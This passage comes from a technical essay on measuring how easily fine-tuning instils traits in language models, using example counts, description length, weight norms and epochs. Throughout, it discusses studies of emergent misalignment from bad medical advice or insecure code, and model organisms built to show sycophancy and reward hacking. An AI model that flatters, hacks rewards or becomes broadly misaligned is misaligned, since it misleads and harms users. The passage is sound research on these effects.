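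Measuring each behaviour's gain in percentage points removes the advantage of starting at a higher rate, but it counts a rise from 2% to 32% as equal to a rise from 30% to 60%. It also fails when the starting rate is too high, since a behaviour that starts at 80% cannot gain 30 points.

The share of the total gain, which Ritz and colleagues call a relative effective dose, adjusts for both the starting rate and the ceiling. If a curve has levelled off, half of its gain falls at the midpoint of F, whatever those two values are. In the example, careless medical advice is the easiest trait to instil by this measure, even though its rate never passes 42%. The measure describes only how soon a trait reaches its total gain, so a trait that hardly changes can score well.

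The answer also depends on what counts as the full gain. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Je and Raffel's model went from 25% to 65%, but they set the top of the scale at human performance, 90%. Half the gain is therefore 57.5% on their scale and 45% on a scale that ends at the model's own best score. Behaviours seldom have a human benchmark, so the top has to be the highest rate observed. If the curve is still rising at the largest training set, training on more examples will raise the halfway mark and change the count.

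Finally, a fixed change in log-odds multiplies the odds of the behaviour by the same factor wherever it starts. An increase of 2 multiplies them by about 7.4, which takes 30% to 76%, 10% to 45%, and 2% to 13%. This is reasonable if one thinks of training as adding a fixed amount to some internal tendency that the rate reflects. The probit scale is similar but uses the normal distribution, so a rate of 50% is 0 and a rate of 84% is about 1. The two scales are almost interchangeable for rates near 50% but differ for rare behaviours. A probit increase of 1.2 gives counts of 430 for flattery and 203 for overconfidence, close to the log-odds counts, but it gives 97 for careless medical advice, where log-odds gives 55.

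Both scales are also sensitive to errors in a low starting rate. With 200 test responses, a rate of 2% is four responses, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The log-odds target for careless medical advice could then be anywhere from about 4% to 28%, and reaching it could take anywhere from fewer than 50 examples to 200, so I would not trust a ranking based on so few responses.

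None of the four is correct for every purpose. The experimenter should choose one before seeing the curves, as with the threshold level, and should publish the rates, including the rate at zero examples, so that readers can calculate the other three.

### Checking for parallel curves

Laboratories that test drugs and vaccines check that two curves are parallel before summarising the difference between them as a single ratio. If the check is only that the shapes do not differ significantly, a poor experiment passes more easily than a good one, because noisy data seldom produce significant differences.

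Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the curves are similar. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, on a laboratory test for a vaccine ingredient, describes a switch to this approach. Its rule was to compute a relative potency only if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the slopes lay between 0.67 and 1.50, and the interval for the ratio of the upper limits between 0.50 and 2.00. A noisy experiment fails because its intervals are wide. Traits A and B, whose slopes have a ratio of 4, would fail however precise the data were.

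Those margins were provisional even for the vaccine, and an experimenter studying behaviour should set her own according to how much variation in the ratio of the counts she can tolerate. Suppose the slopes are 2 and 1.33, just within the allowed margin. Between thresholds of 20% and 80%, the ratio then varies from 21% below its midpoint value to 27% above it, which seems acceptable for most purposes. The margin for the upper limits is much too loose for elicitation rates. Two traits with upper limits of 60% and 100% could pass, because the limits differ by a factor of 1.67, yet only the second trait can reach a threshold of 70%.

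If the curves pass the check, fitting them together gives a more precise ratio than fitting them separately. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, a study of a cancer drug, fits curves that have passed with common limits and a common slope, leaving only the sideways shift to estimate. Fitting the curves together without the check would assume that the ratio is constant.

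### An interval for the ratio

The ratio needs its own confidence interval, and it is easiest to work in doublings, because

log₂ ρ = log₂ n*_B − log₂ n*_A

If the two counts have independent errors of e_A and e_B doublings, the error in log₂ ρ is √(e_A² + e_B²). As with a single curve, each count's error is roughly the error in the measured rate divided by how much the rate rises per doubling of the examples.

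At the 50% threshold, A's rate is rising by 50 points per doubling of the number of examples and B's by 12.5. The seven-point sampling error for 200 responses is therefore equivalent to 0.14 doublings for A and 0.56 for B. The combined error is 0.58 doublings, almost all of it from B. This gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.2 for the ratio of 1.5, so the data only just favour A. Comparing the separate intervals for A (91 to 110) and B (102 to 221) would have been misleading here, because they overlap even though the interval for the ratio narrowly excludes 1.

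This is a version of the delta method, which Ritz and colleagues' package uses by default. The package also offers Fieller's method, which works with the ratio directly. With fewer than about 15 to 20 observations, Ritz and colleagues suggest estimating the logarithm of the midpoint, because its errors are more likely to be roughly normal. An experiment with six or seven dataset sizes may well have that few observations.

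The calculation above leaves out differences between training runs. To include them, the experimenter can use the same bootstrap as for a single curve and compute a new ratio from each pair of resampled curves. When both behaviours share test prompts, the experimenter should resample those prompts together, since the errors in the two curves are not independent.

### What to report instead of one number

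When relative potency isn't constant, Dinse and Umbach favour describing it as a function of dose or of response. For two behaviours, a short table of thresholds does this well enough. Here it is for A and B, with intervals that allow only for 200 test responses at each point:

| Threshold | n* for A | n* for B | Ratio, B to A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62 | 22 | 0.35 | 0.22–0.58 |
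| 50% | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.2 |
| 80% | 162 | 1,025 | 6.3 | 3.9–10.4 |

Neither trait is easier to train overall, because B begins to appear after fewer examples but A needs fewer to become dominant in the model's responses.

The slope, starting rate and ceiling of each curve belong beside the table. All three, along with the midpoint, come from fitting the four-parameter version of the logistic curve:

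r(n) = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) / (1 + e^(−s(log₂ n − log₂ m)))

The fit can include the original model's rate even though a logarithmic axis has no zero, because the formula approaches r₀ as n approaches zero. The ceiling r_max is harder to estimate. If the rate is still climbing at the largest n tested, the fitted ceiling is an extrapolation, and it is more honest to report the ceiling as "at least" the highest observed rate.

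Viering and Loog advise trying several formulas and reporting all the parameters of the best one, along with how well it fits. The fit matters because these formulas describe curves that never reverse direction. When Yan and colleagues fitted a standard four-parameter formula to their classifier curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger for curves that at some point got worse with more data. For a behaviour whose rate dips, the table of measured counts is a better guide than the fitted slope.

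## Measuring ease in bits or weight change instead of examples

Every count so far treats each example as one unit. But one example can be a ten-token answer and another a 1,000-token essay, and examples also differ in how much of the response the model already predicts.

Suppose the model passes the threshold for flattery after training on 100 replies of 20 tokens each, and for careless medical advice after 50 replies of 200 tokens each. The medical advice takes half as many examples but five times as many response tokens (10,000 compared with 2,000). Counting tokens corrects for length, but it weights every token equally, regardless of how probable the model considered it.

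Counting bits corrects for that too. A token that the model gives probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits, which is about 0.01 bits at a probability of 99% and 10 bits at one in 1,000. If the original model averages 3 bits per token on flattery and 0.5 bits per token on medical advice, the flattery set comes to 6,000 bits and the medical set to 5,000. By this measure, the two behaviours are almost equally easy to instil.

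These bits are the training loss in other units. Training programs usually report the loss per token in nats, which use natural logarithms, so the experimenter gets the total in bits by multiplying by the number of response tokens and dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693. A compression program that uses the model's probabilities can store the response in a file of almost exactly that many bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that a LoRA adapter trained on the relevant subject can make such compression about twice as good.

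### Excess description length

The model could never learn some of those 6,000 bits, such as which of several equally good compliments the writer happened to choose. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues separate what the model learns from what stays unpredictable. They define excess description length (EDL) as

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

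Here ℓ is the loss on example i, summed over its response tokens, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights just before the model trains on that example. The final weights are θ*, and L_test is their average loss per held-out example of the same kind.

To explain the sum, they imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model, the same training recipe and the same prompts, but only Alice has the responses. She uses the model to compress the first response and sends it to Bob, who decompresses it with his copy. Both then train on that response, which keeps their models identical, and repeat the process with the next one. By the end Bob has the trained model, and the sum is the number of bits Alice sent. The term n · L_test is the number of bits she would still need to send the responses for n new examples using the final model. Subtracting it from the sum gives the information that went into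 the weights and helps with new examples.

Suppose five examples take 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits to encode, each measured before the model trains on it, and the final test loss is 2 bits per example. Alice sends 20 bits in total. Five new examples would take 10 bits at the final loss, so the EDL is the difference, 10 bits. The five examples contribute 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 bits to the EDL, whereas a count of examples gives them all the same weight. If the five responses total 50 tokens, the EDL is 0.2 bits per token.

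The measurements depend on the order of the examples, and a single run with few examples gives a noisy estimate. Averaging the results over several shuffles of the set reduces this noise.

### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar measure, surplus description length (SDL), as a companion to the ε sample complexity described above:

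SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

L(i) is the expected loss at step i, and ε is the same tolerance as before. The sample complexity is only the dataset size at which the loss reaches ε, while the SDL is the area between the loss curve and ε up to that point.

With ε = 2 in the five-example case, the SDL is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. The sample complexity is three, because the loss reaches 2 after three examples. With ε = 3, the SDL is 7 bits and the sample complexity is two.

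Example counts and SDL can give different ratios. In one experiment, Whitney and colleagues trained small networks to label words by part of speech, using the internal states of ELMo, an older language model. With a tolerance of 0.1, the network needed 237,967 examples with ELMo's middle layer and 474,838 with the top layer, a ratio of 2.0. The SDL was 2,765 nats for the middle layer and 7,070 for the top layer, a ratio of 2.6.

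EDL uses the final model's loss in place of SDL's chosen tolerance, ε. It can therefore be computed from any finite dataset, whereas with SDL the data may run out before the loss reaches ε, leaving only a lower bound. But EDL's target loss varies between runs, and EDL is low both when a model had little left to learn and when it failed to learn anything. For a trait, the number of bits is hard to interpret without the change in elicitation rate.

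If ε is L*, the lowest loss the model could reach, the two are related by

EDL = SDL − n · (L_test − L*)

so EDL is never the larger. Donoway and colleagues show that the difference per example disappears as n grows, provided the model approaches L*. The totals may still move apart. If the final model is 0.1 bits above L* after 100 examples and 0.01 bits above it after 10,000, the difference between the two measures grows from 10 bits to 100.

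### The recipe still matters

The number of bits depends on the training recipe as well as the trait. The table illustrates this with invented results for the same five examples.

| Training | Cost of each example before training on it | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, one epoch | 8, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 10 |
| The same, with a useful second epoch | 8, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
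| Lower learning rate, more epochs | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 2 | 20 |
| One batch of five, more epochs | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2 | 30 |
| One at a time, far too many epochs | 8, 5, 3, 2, 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

Later epochs add nothing to the sum, because Bob already has the responses, but they change the test loss. A lower learning rate makes the early examples less useful for predicting the later ones. With one batch of five, the original model predicts every response before its first update. This matters for small datasets, because with 50 examples in batches of 25, the original model predicts the first half of the data and a model with only one update predicts the rest.

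The negative value in the last row means that training left the model worse at predicting new examples than it had been, on average, during the first epoch. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no update is expected to raise the loss on new examples. Each example's loss is measured before the model trains on it, so its expected value is that intermediate model's loss on new data. The expected EDL is then the sum of the gaps between each intermediate model's loss and the final one's, and none of these gaps is negative if the condition holds. The proof also assumes that the training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. High learning rates can violate the condition on updates, and so can memorising the training set, which is a real risk when someone trains for many epochs on 25 examples.

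Donoway and colleagues regard the dependence on the training recipe as a feature, because recipes differ in how much they extract from the same data. They advise using the same recipe for all measurements being compared. That makes two numbers comparable, but the recipe may still work better for training flattery than for training medical advice.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

*Bits That Count*, the experimental companion to that paper, uses EDL to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. It covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

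Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in any of eight ways, each leading to a different response. An example that fits only one of them carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is enough to determine how the model answers every later prompt. One example can have this much effect because the model doesn't have to learn how to answer in any of the eight ways.

Donoway and colleagues summarise the companion paper's main measurements, made on Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. In elicitation, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew. In teaching, it rose at first, presumably because a model has to learn several parts of a new ability before any of them helps much.

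The best evidence that prior ability causes the difference is an intervention. The experimenters first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then trained it on a task that had previously shown the teaching pattern. The task now showed the elicitation pattern, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. In a separate control, they shuffled the labels, and EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

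Donoway and colleagues also divided EDL by the number of trainable parameters. LoRA began to do clearly worse than training all the weights at about 0.01–0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, and above 1 bit per parameter in teaching. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The teaching threshold is near that capacity, but the elicitation threshold is far below it, and Donoway and colleagues do not establish why.

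Dividing the bits by the number of parameters can show whether an adapter is too small, but it's a poor way to compare traits across adapters. A trait that took 120,000 bits would come to 0.1 bits per parameter in Gröger and colleagues' rank-1 adapter, which has 1.2 million parameters, and 0.0016 in their rank-64 adapter, which has 74 million.

An experimenter might hope to use the rising or falling pattern to find out whether a model was already inclined to flatter. The tasks in *Bits That Count* mostly test ability, though, so it's uncertain whether the pattern carries over to traits. The range of dataset sizes can also hide it. Donoway and colleagues work through a case in which a model must meet K separate concepts, each of which saves Δ bits per example once the model knows it. The expected EDL per example is

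(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

which peaks at about n = 1.79K. With 100 concepts and Δ = 1, it is 0.09 bits per example after 20 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. If the smallest dataset had 200 examples, the experimenter would see only the fall and might conclude that the model had known everything beforehand.

### Format and rare inputs

The curve can also fall because the model is learning the format of the answers. Suppose every response opens with the same unfamiliar phrase, which adds 4 bits to the loss at first and none after ten examples. The content adds 1 bit at first and takes 200 examples to learn. If both amounts fall in a straight line, as Donoway and colleagues assume in a model of this kind, the EDL after ten examples is about 22 bits, of which only 0.3 come from the content. After 200 examples, the content accounts for 100 of the 122 bits.

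EDL per example falls from 2.2 bits at ten examples to 0.47 at around 94, then rises to 0.61 at 200. Someone who stopped at 90 examples would see only the fall, which is the pattern of elicitation, even though the content was entirely new to the model.

Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that give the answer. This works for a multiple-choice question, but it's less clear what to leave out of a flattering reply. An opening such as "What a brilliant question!" is both a stock phrase and an instance of the behaviour. In careless medical advice, by contrast, a 200-token answer might be dangerous because of one wrong dose. Most of the bits in a set of such answers may reflect the writer's style and typical response length, and only a few the carelessness.

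EDL can also be small for a behaviour that is very common on the prompts where it matters, if those prompts are rare. A rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the inputs lowers the average loss by only πΔ. Suppose learning to give careless medical advice saves 50 bits per medical response. The average saving is then 50 bits per example on a purely medical dataset, but only 1 bit on a dataset of general conversation where 2% of the prompts are medical. A trait like flattery doesn't have this problem, because it can appear in nearly any conversation.

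EDL is also an in-domain measure, because the test loss has to come from the same kind of data as the training set. It can describe how a model learns to give bad medical advice, but it can't measure how much of that training it took to make the model recommend crimes when asked about something else. The experimenter still needs test prompts and an elicitation rate for that.

### How far the weights move

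Another approach is to measure how much the model has to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does this by counting trained parameters. One can also measure the norm of the weight change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* applies this idea to the question of why a model trained on bad medical advice so often learns to be harmful on all questions (the general solution) rather than only on medical ones (the narrow solution). Both solutions fit the training data, and we can't answer the question by counting examples.

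The team first needed a narrow solution to compare with the general one, and it was difficult to produce. In the project's early results, a model given ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice answered about 60% of medical questions badly and was misaligned on about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other topics didn't confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad. General misalignment disappeared only when good advice outnumbered bad by twelve to one, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

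They therefore added a penalty to the loss:

loss = L(bad medical advice) + λ · KL(other topics)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions are from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the other topics, GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a parallel one in a field such as finance, and the team used both good and bad answers. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

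The team made this comparison with rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA adapters, and with a steering vector, which is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer. They called a solution efficient if it reached a low training loss with a small norm, and tested this by scaling each trained adapter by a range of factors and measuring the loss each time. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

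For stability, they mixed noise into the trained weights:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

Here x is the trained adapter, y is random noise at right angles to it, and ε is now the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, the result is 0.8 of the adapter plus 0.6 of the noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three set-ups.

Part of the efficiency result was expected. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the loss on bad medical advice, while the narrow solution also has to keep the penalty low, so with equally thorough training the narrow solution can't reach a lower loss. But this doesn't explain its larger norm or greater sensitivity to noise. Nor does it explain why a narrowly misaligned model became generally misaligned when the team removed the penalty and continued training. The model could have stayed narrowly misaligned and improved on medical questions.

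One possible reason is that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and occasional failures raise the loss a lot. If a generally misaligned model has a loss of 2 bits on every training response, while a narrowly misaligned one has a loss of 1.8 bits on 95% of them and 12 bits on the 5% where it misses the topic, the narrow model's average loss is 2.31 bits. But language models are good at recognising medical questions, so it isn't obvious why they would miss so many.

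### A threshold in weights

The same scaling could give a counterpart to n* for any trait. For example, an experimenter could train an adapter for flattery, multiply it by 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and find the smallest norm at which the elicitation rate reaches 50%. She should measure the norm of the product BA, not of A and B separately, because doubling B and halving A changes the norm of each matrix but leaves the model the same.

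Comparing that norm with the one for careless medical advice would be harder than comparing two solutions to the same dataset. A change of a given size can have a large effect in one layer and almost none in another. The learning rate and the number of updates also affect how far the weights move. Scaling an adapter tests only the direction that training found, so a smaller change in another direction might produce the same flattery.

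Scaling up a model's adapters can, however, reveal a shift that the elicitation rate misses. Some of the narrow models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the team scaled up their adapters.

Weight change and example counts can also rank behaviours differently by ease. When the team trained for many epochs on very few distinct examples, a rank-1 adapter learned narrow misalignment from about four examples, and general misalignment sometimes appeared with five. The narrow solution therefore took fewer examples, although it was less efficient when measured by weight change. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so the narrow solution might not have come first at a threshold of 50%.

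## Passes over the data and the number of updates

Larger training sets usually come with longer training. If the flattery experimenter trains for three epochs in batches of ten, her model gets 30 updates from 100 examples and 300 from 1,000. If the larger set produces more flattery, the cause might be the extra examples or the extra updates, and the learning curve can't show which.

With n examples, E epochs and a batch size of B,

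updates = n × E / B

where n/B rounds up if the last batch is incomplete. As long as E and B stay the same, the horizontal axis of the learning curve measures the length of training as well as the number of examples.

When the dataset is small, training may be too short. According to *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), the usual three passes over 1,000 examples gave BERT, an early language model, only 96 updates, and longer training could improve its performance. Tasks also differed in how many updates they needed. If traits differ in the same way, a trait could seem to need many examples when it really needs many updates.

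Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, separated the effect of having few examples from the effect of making few updates. They trained BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks, using 25 random seeds. When they trained for three epochs, many more runs failed (did no better than always guessing the most common label) than with the full datasets. When they gave the small sets as many updates as the full ones, the extra failures almost disappeared, but performance was still lower than with the full data. A curve that plots performance against the number of examples, with epochs fixed, therefore combines the failures caused by short training with the lower performance caused by the lack of examples.

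### Three designs

An experimenter can fix the number of epochs, fix the number of updates, or train on each set until the model meets a stopping rule. The table compares these designs for sets of 100 and 1,000 examples, in batches of ten.

| Design | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed epochs (3) | 30 updates, 3 passes | 300 updates, 3 passes | How many examples does it take with this recipe? |
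| Fixed updates (300) | 300 updates, 30 passes | 300 updates, 3 passes | Do more distinct examples help if the amount of training is the same? |
| Stopping rule | As many passes as the rule requires | As many passes as the rule requires | How many examples are enough if the model learns each set equally well? |

No design isolates the number of examples completely. With the batch size fixed, adding examples means either more updates or fewer passes over each example.

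Fixing the number of epochs suits practical questions if that number matches the one used in practice. A company that makes two passes over its data should want a count measured with two passes. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show how much matching repetition can matter in pretraining. They used short trial runs to find the best mixture of web text and a small, high-quality dataset. The small dataset repeated less often in a short run than it would in the full one, so the mixture that did best in the trials contained too much of it. For their largest model, the best share of web text estimated from a trial with a sixteenth of the full run's text was off by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also shrank the small dataset so that it repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 0.10.

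Studies of stray data can avoid the confound by varying the share of bad examples in a training set of fixed size. Wang and colleagues did this, so the number of epochs and updates was the same at every point on their curve.

### Fewer examples and more passes

Kopiczko and colleagues made the most thorough comparison at a fixed number of updates, using nested sets of 200 to 51,200 examples that contain long, written-out reasoning. They trained for between 1 and 256 epochs with a batch size of one, so the number of updates is examples times epochs, and they capped updates at 51,200. They tested the models on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

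The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for runs of 51,200 updates. The last row gives the share of response tokens in the training data that Olmo3-7B's top prediction matched after training.

| Examples | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12,800 | 25,600 | 51,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 36.5 | 27.6 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
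| Qwen3-8B | 30.4 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 25.4 | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.4 | 18.7 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 29.1 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 8.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, tokens matched | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.2 | 84.1 | 78.8 | 75.7 |

Olmo3-7B reached 39% accuracy after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples. Its accuracy levelled off once it had memorised nearly all of the training data. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, memorised the data faster. It did best at eight epochs and then got much worse.

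These curves would be hard to turn into a count. At a threshold of 30%, Olmo3-7B passes with 400 examples but fails with 12,800. Qwen3-4B passes a threshold of 25% only with 3,200 and 6,400 examples.

Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by another model. With 16 epochs, accuracy rose from 26.1% with 400 examples to 35.5% with 1,600, but the larger set received four times as many updates. Four epochs on the 1,600 examples, which take the same 6,400 updates as 16 epochs on 400, gave 22.1%. The extra updates therefore raised accuracy by 13 points, while the extra examples lowered it by 4 points when the number of updates was equal.

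New examples helped once the model had trained on the old ones many times. After 25,600 updates, accuracy was 30.1% with 800 examples and 35.5% with 1,600.

The same results show how far the number of epochs can move a count. Interpolating on a logarithmic axis, as before, gives these counts for an accuracy of 30%:

| Epochs | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | more than 6,400 | about 1,790 | about 710 | about 780 |

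The counts are rough because each comes from only two dataset sizes and the team lists a single random seed. Even so, cutting the epochs from 16 to 4 raises the count about ninefold or more, with the same model, kind of data and tests. That increase is nearly as large as the tenfold difference between flattery and careless medical advice in the invented example at the start.

### Would the same happen with traits?

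For each model, Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch on 51,200 examples. If anything, this favoured the single-epoch runs, so it can't easily explain why repetition gave better results. The runs with many epochs might have done better still at a rate chosen for them, and the size of the measured gap depends partly on this choice.

It's less clear what accuracy on hard reasoning problems implies for flattery, because much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers after one epoch, against 89% after 32, and unfinished answers count as wrong. On the science questions, it finished 31% of its answers after one epoch and 99% after 16, but accuracy among finished answers hardly changed (43% and 41%). The answers it finished after one epoch may have been to easier questions, so this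 comparison could hide some improvement in reasoning.

Finishing an answer is a behaviour too, and anyone can score it as present or absent. Repeating a few examples taught it better than showing many once. This is some reason to expect repetition to work better for traits that are a consistent manner of answering, but it's an inference from one habit.

Other evidence suggests that repetition does not generally help. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on customers' tasks, such as support and leasing. After about two epochs, the loss on held-out examples began to rise, a judge saw no improvement in the answers, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding fresh examples did lower the loss. Tripling the examples in a one-epoch run also triples the updates, but the updates alone can't explain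 the lower loss, because extra passes also add updates and didn't help.

Held-out loss also rose with repetition in the reasoning experiments, so the two teams agree on that point. They disagree about whether the model can improve at its task while the loss rises. The answer probably depends on the task, so an experimenter would have to test each trait.

Few experiments vary the number of epochs used to train a behavioural trait, and their results are mixed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports misalignment rates after one, two and three epochs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned from misaligned teacher models. With supervised fine-tuning, the average rate was 31.9%, then 33.0%, then 33.5%, so the first epoch produced nearly all of the misalignment. With another training method, which the paper calls OPD, the average rate rose from 34.8% to 42.2%.

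A small rise in the misalignment rate can change the count if the rate is close to the threshold. When the teacher had learned to give bad advice, supervised fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of 37.6%, 39.2% and 40.3% after one, two and three epochs. At a threshold of 40%, that dataset is large enough only after the third epoch.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a larger effect of continued training. Its method suppresses emergent misalignment by constraining selected features inside the model during fine-tuning. This worked well for one epoch, but the misalignment eventually returned with further passes over the data. In the one-epoch runs, the learning rate fell steadily to zero. The longer runs used a constant rate of half that initial value, so the average step size in the first epoch was about the same, but they had no final period of small steps. Someone who tested only one epoch would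 conclude that the dataset was too small to misalign the protected model.

Enough passes over the data may make the example count almost meaningless, as with the adapter that learned to give bad medical advice from about four examples. If several traits can each be trained by repeating a handful of examples, their counts will all be close to the minimum, and any difference between the traits will show up in the number of updates instead.

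### When to stop

The third design doesn't require choosing a number of epochs, but it does require a rule for deciding when the model has learned enough. Je and Raffel kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Kopiczko and colleagues instead suggest adding epochs until the model predicts nearly every training token correctly. The two rules would have given very different models in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, because validation loss was already rising while accuracy was still improving.

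A rule that stops training once the model has memorised the examples can still give two behaviours different amounts of training. If the flattering replies vary a lot in wording and the careless medical answers follow a template, the model will need more passes to memorise the flattery. It will then get more training on flattery because of how the examples are worded, which has nothing to do with either trait.

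Training loss is another candidate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset and looked for models that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They found no strong examples. This suggests that, for one dataset, stopping at a given loss may remove some of the differences between schedules. But the experimenter still doesn't know which loss for flattery corresponds to which loss for medical advice, since the original model may predict one kind of response much better than the other.

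For emergent misalignment, a natural rule is to stop training once the model has learned the narrow task. This rule can determine whether misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports an experiment that trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch in batches of 128, which gives only 43 updates. After eight updates, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in another. At that point it showed no statistically significant misalignment compared with a copy trained on secure code, but misalignment appeared later in both runs.

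Seven of the runs on insecure code ended with significant misalignment, and stopping when the model had learned about 90% of the skill would have avoided it in five of them. When the same team trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after 39% of the learning on average, and stopping at 90% never avoided it. This may be partly because the medical advice is closer in subject to the misalignment test. Bad medical advice looks far more likely than insecure code to cause broad misalignment if every run stops at 90%, and the difference is smaller, though still large, if all runs continue to the end.

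The paper attributes the late misalignment to overtraining, but the model trained for a single epoch, so each update also brought new examples. It had seen 1,024 examples by the eighth update and all 5,400 by the end. The misalignment might need more updates, more distinct examples, or both. Training for all 43 updates on only the first 1,024 examples would help to tell these apart.

Forty-three updates is also a small number, since one epoch on the same data with a batch size of four would give 1,350. Some of the open models that never became misaligned might have done so with more updates, although changing the batch size would also affect how far a model could safely move at each update.

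An experimenter could also stop training when the elicitation rate levels off. This comes closest to measuring how many examples the trait needs under the best conditions. But she would have to choose the stopping point on one set of prompts and measure the rate on another, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true rate.

### Two recipes that are easy to mistake for thresholds

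Researchers often publish the size of a training set that worked, but this is not necessarily the number of examples needed. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) built model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour so that researchers can test methods on them. For their models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, they used about 20 examples to instil sycophancy and about 1,000 to instil reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. These sizes alone do not show that sycophancy is fifty times as easy to instil.

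The model saw each sycophancy example ten times and each reward-hacking example five times, which makes 200 presentations for sycophancy and 5,000 for reward hacking, a ratio of 25 to 1. The batch size was 1 for sycophancy and 16 for reward hacking, so sycophancy took 200 updates and reward hacking about 310. Elsewhere in the paper, Africa and Mani give three epochs for reward hacking instead of five, which would make about 190 updates, slightly fewer than for sycophancy.

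| | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Presentations | 200 | 3,000–5,000 | 15–25 |
| Updates | 200 | 190–310 | 0.9–1.6 |

Africa and Mani chose these numbers without looking for the smallest set that would work, so none of the ratios measures which behaviour is easier to instil. Ten examples might have been enough for sycophancy, and 50 for reward hacking. They also excluded runs in which the training failed to produce the behaviour, which is reasonable for their purpose but would make a count of the examples needed too low.

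They explain that the small sycophancy set needed more epochs and smaller batches to prevent overfitting. This is surprising, since extra passes over 20 examples would normally make overfitting more likely. The update formula suggests a simpler reason, which is that five epochs with batches of 16 would have given the model only ten updates on the sycophancy set. If ten updates had left the model unchanged, an experimenter who used the same training settings for both behaviours would have concluded that 20 examples were too few.

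For their 70-billion-parameter models, Africa and Mani lowered the learning rate and doubled the number of epochs, to 20 for sycophancy and 10 for reward hacking. They assumed that more training steps can make up for smaller ones.

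## Learning rate, schedule and batch size

How far training moves a model depends on the size of its updates as well as their number. With AdamW and similar optimisers, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Over a whole run, then, a weight can't move much further than the sum of the learning rates:

|θ_end − θ_start| ≲ Σₜ ηₜ

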